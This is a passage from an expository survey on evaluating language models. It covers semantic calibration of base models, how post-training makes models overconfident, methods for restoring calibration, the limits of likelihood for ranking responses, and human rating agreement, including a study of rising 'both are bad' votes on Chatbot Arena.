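One measure of confidence is exp(−semantic entropy), and another is the largest share of sampled answers with the same meaning. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, so the entropy-based confidence is 0.45, while the largest share is 0.70. If the model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions with these shares, the model is calibrated when confidence is the largest share, but badly underconfident when it is based on entropy. The results below use the largest share, which is essentially the measure Lamb et al. (2025) used in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*.

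### Why pretraining should produce semantic calibration

Pretraining scores a model on predicting tokens, not on the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should still lead to semantic calibration, because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss.

Among all the questions on which a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.70, its most common answer might match the reference on only 60%. The model could lower its confidence on these questions to 0.60 by multiplying the probability of every string in its top class by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3. The negative log-likelihood of the reference text would rise by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the top answer was right and fall by 0.288 on the other 40%. The average would fall by about 0.023 per question, although the model would have learned no new facts.

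The same argument works for any confidence. Let c be the model's confidence in its top class, and let a be 1 if the reference belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't. If the model multiplies the weight of every string in the class by eᵗ and rescales, its loss changes by

log(1 − c + c × eᵗ) − a × t.

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. Averaged over all questions with confidence c, the slope is confidence minus accuracy. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small adjustment in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the loss is already at its minimum, because the curve is convex. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any collapsing function. They build on the work of Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues on yes-or-no predictions in *When Does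 Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023).

The proof doesn't show that training will remove these easy reductions, and Błasiok and colleagues give a simple case where training doesn't. Points of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and points of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of belonging to the second class is 0 on the left, one half where the classes overlap, and 1 on the right. Logistic regression has to fit these steps with a single smooth S-shaped curve. The curve that minimizes the loss is miscalibrated, and logistic regression can't add the correction that would fix it.

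A large neural network can represent such corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained model has already made nearly all the improvements it could easily learn. The closest existing theorem is roughly that if small networks can represent a correction, the best network of a somewhat larger size will have little left to gain from it. Calibration also depends on how developers train the model. Guo and colleagues studied an image classifier that became more accurate but less calibrated during one stretch of training. Its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on those images got worse. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

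The other uncertain step concerns what is easy to learn. Lowering the probability of every answer that means Paris sounds simple, but the model writes one token at a time. Let g be the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top class if a given token comes next. The adjustment then becomes

new probability of token ∝ old probability × [1 + (eᵗ − 1) × g].

Moving the model's confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 requires an eᵗ of about 0.64. If the answer opens with "Paris", g is close to 1 and the factor is about 0.64. If it opens with "Lyon", g is 0 and the factor is 1. An opening "The" leaves g at 0.70, so its factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" loses a seventh of its probability, "Lyon" gains a third, and "The" stays the same. To make this correction, the model must be able to predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer Paris, but not whether Paris is right.

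Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could carry out the correction if the model had these values of g. They don't prove that training would produce this addition, so this step is also partly conjecture. The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining data, since calibration on one kind of text doesn't guarantee calibration on another.

### Three predictions

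If the argument is right, base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. This should hold for both one-word answers and full sentences, because a model can predict which answers it is likely to give before it generates the wording.

RLHF, DPO and RLVR can also break calibration, because they don't minimize the log loss on which the argument depends. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, one answer to a hard question has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. To minimize log loss, the model should give the two answers in those proportions. But if training rewards only correct answers, a model that gives the first answer with probability s earns an average reward of 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest when s is 1. The model then gives the first answer with 100% confidence and is right 70% of the time. A model trained with these methods may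 still be calibrated, but the theory no longer provides a reason to expect it. This doesn't apply to SFT, which still uses log loss.

The remaining prediction is that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model. Reasoning helps because it lets the model reach an answer it couldn't have produced immediately. For the same reason, the model usually can't predict that answer before it starts reasoning, so it lacks the values of g that the correction needs.

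### What base models do

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took questions from two math collections, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two trivia collections, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They used up to 10,000 questions from each collection, showed the model five worked examples before each question, and sampled 50 answers to it. They measured error with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

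Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. On competition math, Qwen3-8B-Base had a calibration error of 0.017 when it gave only the answer and 0.031 when it wrote a sentence. This fits the idea that calibration depends on an answer's meaning rather than its wording. More accurate models weren't better calibrated than less accurate ones, so an evaluator could learn almost nothing from calibration error about which of these base models answers best. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size.

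Reasoning broke calibration on the math problems, as the theory predicted, and made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many chains of reasoning often ended in other answers. If 30 out of 50 chains reach the right answer and the rest scatter, the confidence is only 0.60, yet over many such questions the most common answer would be right nearly every time. The same base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter doesn't explain the underconfidence.

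The team then tested more directly whether calibration is related to a model's ability to predict its own answers. They sampled 50 answers from a base model for each GSM8K question, then trained a LoRA adapter to produce the final answers in the same proportions, given only the question. A LoRA adapter is a small set of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. When the base model reasoned step by step, the adapter had to produce the resulting answers without the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out questions, the team measured the KL divergence between the adapter's answers and the original model's. A small divergence meant the model could easily learn to predict its own answers.

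The test covered 15 cases, using Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes with three answer styles each. Where the adapter predicted answers well, the original model was also well calibrated. Divergence and calibration error were both large when models reasoned step by step, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences. That last case is the most informative, because it shows the two problems occurring together without step-by-step reasoning. But all 15 cases come from one model family and one set of math problems, and the difference between reasoning and answering directly accounts for much of the pattern. The test therefore supports the theory but doesn't show that difficulty in predicting answers causes poor calibration. Because the adapter needs no answer key, someone could in principle use it to predict whether a base model will be calibrated on questions whose answers nobody has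 checked.

### Deciding which meanings are correct

France has only one capital, so the reference answer determines which class is right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which over-the-counter drug to take for a headache. Of 20 sampled answers, 12 recommend ibuprofen and 6 recommend acetaminophen, both of which are acceptable. The largest class has a share of only 0.6, although 90% of the answers are acceptable. (The paper puts the confidence at 0.3, which is the share of the smaller class.) In the paper's tests on factual questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one right answer to 62% on questions with six, while agreement among its samples fell from 51% to 36%.

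An evaluator could merge the two drugs into a class of suitable painkillers, which would raise the confidence to 0.9, but someone would first have to decide which drugs belong in the class. That is feasible for factual questions with a short list of answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues chose subjects where they could list every right answer and rejected requests such as naming a great scientist, because no list would be complete.

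In the example of the parent whose child has a fever, the choice of classes could determine almost the entire result. The definition allows B to separate any two responses that give different advice. In that case, 50 samples might fall into 50 classes, and the confidence would be 0.02 however good the advice was. The definition also allows B to check only whether a response recommends aspirin. The brief and fuller responses from earlier would then belong to the same class, and the confidence might be close to 1.

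Measured calibration depends just as much on the choice of references. Suppose 30% of the answers people write to such questions tell the parent to give her child aspirin, and 30% of a base model's responses do too. The model's most common answer, which avoids aspirin, has a confidence of 0.70. If the references are a random sample of what people write, that answer matches them 70% of the time and the model is perfectly calibrated. If doctors write the references, the answer matches every time and the model looks underconfident, even though its responses are the same and 30% of them still recommend aspirin.

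## How post-training changes calibration, and what likelihood can still compare

Base models that answer directly are usually about as confident as they are accurate. Post-training tends to break this match, mostly by making models too confident. The size of the effect depends on the training, the questions, and how researchers measure confidence.

### Calibration before and after tuning

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) documented the effect early. It plots confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the base and post-trained models. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was clearly less so. However, GPT-4's average multiple-choice score across a set of exams hardly changed, from 73.7% before RLHF to 74.0% after.

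Developers rarely publish such plots now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence on newer models therefore comes from outside researchers working with open-weight models.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence in more than 650 evaluations, covering post-trained models as well as the base models described earlier. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The team also compared Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This matches their theory's prediction, but the comparison covers only one model lineage.

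An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate. It reaches that limit when the model always gives the same answer to a given question, because its confidence is then 1. The limit is 0.10 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.60 for one that is right 40% of the time. Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error apart from this limit.

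*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of models before and after post-training on short factual answers. The study tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions, with each model choosing the most likely token at each step. Confidence in an answer was the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 |
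|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

Some of the rise in calibration error comes from lower accuracy. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy fell by 10 points, and its average confidence must have risen from roughly 0.58 to 0.74 to produce these calibration errors.

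The confidence measure may also exaggerate the change. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and writes only that token, its confidence is 0.5. If it writes a six-token sentence and gives each of the other five tokens a probability of 0.99, its confidence is 0.88, although the probability of "Paris" is still 0.5. Chat models tend to answer in sentences, which alone can make them look more confident.

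But phrasing alone doesn't explain most of the near-certain errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the same questions, the tuned models repeated the same made-up name for 68.4% of such errors. Semantic confidence would be high for these errors too.

### Why studies of reasoning models seem to disagree

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on math problems when they reasoned in writing. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that Qwen3-8B was heavily overconfident when it solved math problems in writing, and became more so after RLVR. They switched off the model's special reasoning mode and trained it with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. Its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

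Ma and colleagues also calculated calibration error over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five math benchmarks, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 after training, so the model's confidence was a less reliable warning of wrong answers. Ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. By the paper's formula, the first measure could never exceed ordinary ECE, but it does, so the team presumably averaged over only the answers in those bins.

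The two studies differ in at least three ways. Nakkiran and colleagues' underconfident models were base models, while Ma and colleagues started from a model that had already been post-trained, although their tables call it "Base". The problems also differed in difficulty. On GSM8K the most common answer was nearly always right, so no confidence could be much too high, whereas Ma and colleagues' starting model solved only 27.5% of the AIME problems. Finally, the studies measured confidence differently, and the choice of measure can change whether the same model appears overconfident or underconfident.

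In the earlier example, 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer, so the model looks underconfident when confidence is measured by agreement. But once the model has written out its working, that working nearly determines the final number, so each solution might give its own answer a probability of about 0.95. Measured by that probability, the same model is overconfident, because only 60% of its solutions are right.

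Calibration depends on difficulty even when the measure stays the same. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

Other work suggests that RLVR adds little to the overall calibration error of a model that has already been through post-training. Yu and colleagues trained three models with correctness rewards and measured confidence by semantic entropy. Average ECE over four question collections went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 after further GRPO training of Qwen3-4B. They attribute the drop to higher accuracy, since the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

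### Objectives that favor one best answer

Rewarding correctness encourages a model to give its best guess even when it is uncertain. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximizing average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output.

In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents a complete collapse but doesn't preserve calibration. For example, a calibrated starting model might give two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a reward model might score the first answer one point higher. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of the first answer by e², or about 7.4. This raises the answer's probability to 0.95, although the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

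DPO has a related problem because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, no matter how wide it already is. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data, far more than usual. Calibration error rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. When they capped the gap, accuracy held at 47.6%, but calibration error still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, so the unlimited gap explains only part of the damage.

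SFT may also contribute. Huang and colleagues describe it as narrowing the model's choice of first token before preference training makes the leading choice nearly certain. Minimizing log loss should keep a model calibrated on text like its training data, but training data made up of confident model answers may differ a lot from the questions an evaluator asks.

### Rewards for sounding sure

A reward model can also favor confidence directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) for the finding that reward models used in RLHF often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. A chat model trained on such scores learns to sound sure. This would most directly affect its wording and stated confidence. For example, it could tell the parent of a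 feverish child "this is just a virus" when nobody could know that from a message.

Benchmarks can have a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most of them score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, so developers who train toward such scores reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### The chat format

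Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to separate the effect of training from that of the chat format and its special markers. The base models had an average ECE of 0.062. With the same plain prompt, the tuned models had an average of 0.193, so training added 0.131. The chat format added another 0.027, bringing the average to 0.220. *DiCal* (2026) also reports that Llama 3.1 8B is well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and overconfident after it.

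The format seems to matter more when models write their own answers. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues counted near-certain errors with and without it:

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changes to the models' parameters explain most of the increase, but their counts support this only weakly. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the extra errors in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. Without it, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base models. The results may differ from those on MMLU partly because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter in either format, while a chat prompt can change how a model phrases a free-text answer, and therefore the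 average probability of its tokens.

The format also marks an answer as the model's or the user's, which can affect the model's confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The models hadn't chosen any of the answers, but they were more confident in those placed in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 0.16 when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 0.18 when the models stated a percentage, and 0.27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

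Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers that appeared as its own, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer.

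### Adjusting the probabilities afterwards

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which leaves the model alone and softens its probabilities. The model computes a score z for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number τ first:

P(option i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

With two options and a temperature τ of 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't change. Evaluators choose τ by minimizing log loss on questions with known answers.

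But the right temperature depends on the questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one domain generally fails on others. Nakkiran and colleagues' math results illustrate why. Softening the probabilities of a model that is overconfident on competition problems would improve its calibration there but worsen its underconfidence on GSM8K. A chat model gets many kinds of questions, and an evaluator can't fit a separate temperature for each.

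### Training calibration back in

If reward-based training damages calibration, a final round of supervised training might restore it. Xie and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence. After supervised training, average ECE on seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.0%. DPO on the same data reduced ECE only to 0.117, and GRPO to 0.135.

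The source of the training answers made a big difference. On GSM8K, training on the dataset's own solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions the model wrote itself raised it to 94.6%. The main limitation is that Xie and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same seven tasks, including the yes-or-no question about its own answers, so their results don't show that calibration would carry over to other requests.

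Calibration can also be part of the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes one such method, RLCR, in which the model gives an answer along with a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. The average penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1. A model rewarded for the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that using such scores alone may reduce accuracy. Adding c prevents this. A model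 that states its true chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

In Ma and colleagues' math tests, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.372 after plain RLVR and 0.139 after RLCR. Accuracy was 60.4% with plain RLVR and 56.5% with RLCR, but the plain RLVR model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when it had to state its confidence, so much of the gap may come from asking for a confidence. The gap was larger on the 2024 AIME problems, even when both models stated their confidence, with accuracy of 40.0% for plain RLVR and 32.8% for RLCR.

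Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, the changes that improve accuracy work against those that improve calibration. Their method applies the correctness reward only to the solution tokens and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and it reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) separates the two further by reading confidence directly from the model instead of from its words, and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration on math and code.

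Yu and colleagues change the answers themselves. Their reward gives correct answers credit for agreeing with the model's other samples and wrong answers credit for disagreeing with them, so that agreement becomes a sign of correctness. This lowered average ECE from 0.173 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.130 for Mistral. The models hadn't trained on three of the four test collections, so the improvement carried over at least to other factual questions. On the collection they had trained on, Llama's accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 30.8% after plain RLVR.

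### Asking the model

Stated confidence can be used even with models that return only text. Earlier research found that it could be better calibrated than a tuned model's probabilities, but it was worse calibrated in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU results. In the chat format, the six tuned models had an average ECE of 0.61 when they stated a percentage for each option separately, compared with 0.22 for the probabilities of the answer letters.

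Attributing the answer to the user reduced the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average, without retraining. On open-ended questions, the average reduction was 0.15. But all the questions had definite answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the same bias affects more subjective tasks.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that a model may give quite different distributions of answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", so confidence measured with one wording may not reflect the model's uncertainty about the question. They report that spreading the samples over several paraphrases improves uncertainty estimates without lowering accuracy. They tested how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, so their result doesn't show that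 answers given with 70% confidence would be right 70% of the time.

### Whether perfect calibration would be enough

Even if one of these repairs worked perfectly, it would help with some comparisons much more than others.

If two chat models were perfectly calibrated on trivia, an evaluator could rank them without an answer key. Suppose both models answer thousands of questions like "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1930?" A perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a model that averages 0.8 is right more often than one that averages 0.6. However, someone would have needed an answer key to establish that both models were calibrated on questions of this kind.

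If an evaluator counts a response about the feverish four-year-old as correct when it contains no dangerous advice, a calibrated model might give both the brief response and the fuller one a 98% chance of being correct. Those estimates are useful, but they don't show which response would help the parent more. If the evaluator instead counted a response as correct when the parent prefers it, the model's confidence would be a forecast of human preference, and checking it would require asking parents which response they prefer.

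A request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish has no correct answer for a model to be confident about. The model still assigns a probability to every possible poem, and for a perfect predictor of human writing, that probability is how often people would write that poem. If one person in fifty would open with a goldfish in a little glass bowl, and one in a million with the line readers would love most, the perfect predictor makes the first opening 20,000 times more likely. Probability therefore measures how typical a poem is rather than its quality. Choosing the least likely text doesn't help either, because nearly all such texts are gibberish.

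Some of the repairs could make a model worse at writing poems. If an evaluator counted every good poem as correct, Yu and colleagues' reward would be higher when the model repeated one good poem than when it wrote different good ones.

A chat model's probabilities therefore often don't reflect its uncertainty accurately. Even if they did, likelihood still wouldn't be a good way to rank responses to open-ended requests, because correctness is only part of what makes those responses good, and the probability of a particular wording doesn't measure the rest.

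### What likelihood can still compare

Likelihood still supports several narrower comparisons:

- Two base models, or two stages of one model's pretraining, on the same unseen text, using bits per byte if the tokenizers differ.
- Any two models as predictors of human writing or behavior, when prediction is the purpose, as in simulating users.
- Two models on questions with one short, agreed answer, where Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that there is a single target whose probability an evaluator can measure. The prompts should match, and each model's calibration needs checking on similar questions.
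- Two nearly identical sentences under one model, to see which is more plausible, though tuning can make this test less accurate.
- A chat model and its base model, to measure how far post-training has moved or narrowed the probabilities. This describes the change without showing whether it was an improvement.
- One model's answers to different factual questions, to decide which ones to check.

The last use requires only that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, even if calibration is poor. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across five post-trained models, Xie and colleagues found average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, even though average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. When they let Qwen3-4B look up documents only for the quarter of trivia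 questions where its confidence was lowest, its accuracy rose by 9 points, about half the gain from doing so for every question.

However, this signal isn't always present. Huang and colleagues, using semantic entropy, report an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of measure on other questions and found an AUROC of 0.75 for a tuned Llama model before any further training. Anyone who wants to use a chat model's confidence to decide which answers to check should first test that confidence on questions like the ones the model will face.

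## Absolute human ratings and agreement between raters

A chat model's own probabilities can't measure response quality, so evaluators often ask people to judge the responses. The simplest method is an absolute rating, in which a person judges one response by itself. The rater may score the response on a scale, such as 1 to 5, either overall or in one respect such as accuracy. Or the rater may give a pass/fail judgment of whether it meets a standard, such as being fit for a clinic to send to a parent. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat apps also collect absolute ratings, but only from users who choose to click, and those users may reward flattery.

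### Whether a response is good enough

Unlike a ranking, an absolute rating can show whether even the best model is good enough. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index was first released. Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%, nearly twice the 8.3% of Opus 4.8, but its work was still worse than the professional's on more than four-fifths of projects.

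The model with the higher average rating isn't always the better choice. Suppose raters score 100 responses about children's fevers from each of two models. The first model gets a 4 for 95 responses and a 1 for the five that recommend aspirin, so its average is 3.85. The second gets 80 fours and 20 threes, for an average of 3.8. A clinic should choose the second model, and would if it asked raters which responses were safe to send.

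### Agreement beyond chance

Before relying on ratings, evaluators usually have two people rate the same responses to see how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. Here is an example with 100 responses:

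| | Second rater approves | Second rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater approves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First rater rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 of the 100 responses, and each approves 80. If they had each approved 80% of responses independently, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is 68%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Agreement is much weaker than the 80% figure suggests because, as the table shows, when one rater rejects a response, the other rejects it only half the time. A clinic would therefore get quite different results depending on which rater it relied on to catch bad responses.

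Kappa also depends on how often the raters approve responses. If they agree on 80% of responses and each approves half, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each approves 90%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11, because the two raters never reject the same response. Comparing kappas from test sets with different approval rates is therefore risky. On a five-point scale, the basic formula also treats 4 versus 5 as just as large a disagreement as 1 versus 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by counting small disagreements less than large ones.

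### Carelessness, taste and need

A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose ten parents rate the brief response about the four-year-old's fever. Five experienced parents give it a 5 because it gets to the point, and five first-time parents give it a 1 because it leaves them worried. The average is 3, about the same as if ten people had clicked at random. The developer might write different responses for different parents in the first case, but should find better raters in the second.

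Adding raters helps with carelessness because random errors tend to cancel out. The average of 100 careless ratings has about a tenth of the random error of a single rating. But when parents want different things, a larger panel only gives a more precise average of their conflicting views. That average also depends on who is on the panel. If 70% of the parents were experienced, the average would rise from 3 to 3.8 without anyone changing their mind.

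Evaluators can often distinguish carelessness from real differences in preference by showing raters some of the same responses again later. Careless raters tend to contradict themselves, while people with firm preferences give similar ratings both times. Including a few responses with obvious faults, such as advice to give a child aspirin, also helps identify raters who aren't paying attention. If the remaining disagreement is related to a difference between raters, such as whether they have raised a child, it makes sense to report each group's ratings separately.

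Some raters are stricter than others and score every response a point lower. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average, provided the raters saw similar responses. However, this also removes information about whether the responses were good enough, since a rater who found them all unacceptable would end up with the same adjusted average as one who liked them all.

### Errors that lay raters miss

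Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. Song's *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* collected expert ratings of long answers to questions in seven fields, including history, economics and biology, and compared them with crowd workers' ratings. Crowd workers often missed factual errors that the experts reliably found. The experts were also better at judging whether an answer was complete, while crowd workers tended to favor superficial qualities such as conciseness. Existing automatic metrics often missed the same errors as the crowd workers.

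Two parents might both approve a response that gives the wrong advice about ibuprofen and asthma. Their agreement would raise kappa even though neither noticed the error. Adding more parents wouldn't help much if most of them lacked the same knowledge. Adding one doctor wouldn't help much either if the evaluator averaged the ratings, because nine 5s from parents and a 1 from the doctor average 4.6.

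Parents know better than doctors whether a response is clear to them, or too long to read at three in the morning, so it is better to have doctors judge accuracy and omissions, have parents judge clarity and tone, and keep the two sets of ratings separate.

### Standards that rise over time

Even careful raters can change their minds about what is acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for such a change in Chatbot Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Visitors to the site write a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". Arena uses the votes to rank models, but "both are bad" is also an absolute rating because it means neither response was good enough.

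Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether people's verdicts on the same models changed over time, so they needed models that hadn't changed. They used 33 dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 open-weight models. They left out 23 names that could refer to different models at different times. This gave them 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They then fitted a simple model to the votes:

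chance of a "both are bad" vote = level for that pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own baseline, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. It was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), a rapid rise given that only 17.1% of all votes were "both are bad".

Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, and 92% of the votes date from 2024, so the trend comes from many short, overlapping periods. However, 14 pairs drew at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. In all 14, voters rejected both responses more often in the later period, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

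The ranking was much more stable. When voters chose between two models of different strength in 2024, the share choosing the stronger one showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). This makes sense if voters were raising their standards. A voter who rates two responses 7 and 6 out of 10 will choose the first if the pass mark is 5 and reject both if it is 8, but will still think the first is better. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when there were far fewer votes. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, then partly recovered and leveled off from December.

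The models on Arena improved a lot between May 2023 and August 2024. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the end of that period would score about 78% against one from the start, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes rose slightly over the same period, from 19.4% of all votes to 20.6%, so that percentage alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Other explanations for the harsher votes

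Votes on unchanged models could also become harsher because people ask harder questions, companies run the models differently, the website changes, or new voters are stricter than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues tested each of these possibilities:

| Votes included or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for prompt language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
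| Easy, single-message English prompts | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models with stable response lengths only | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair over time | 2.30 |
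| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

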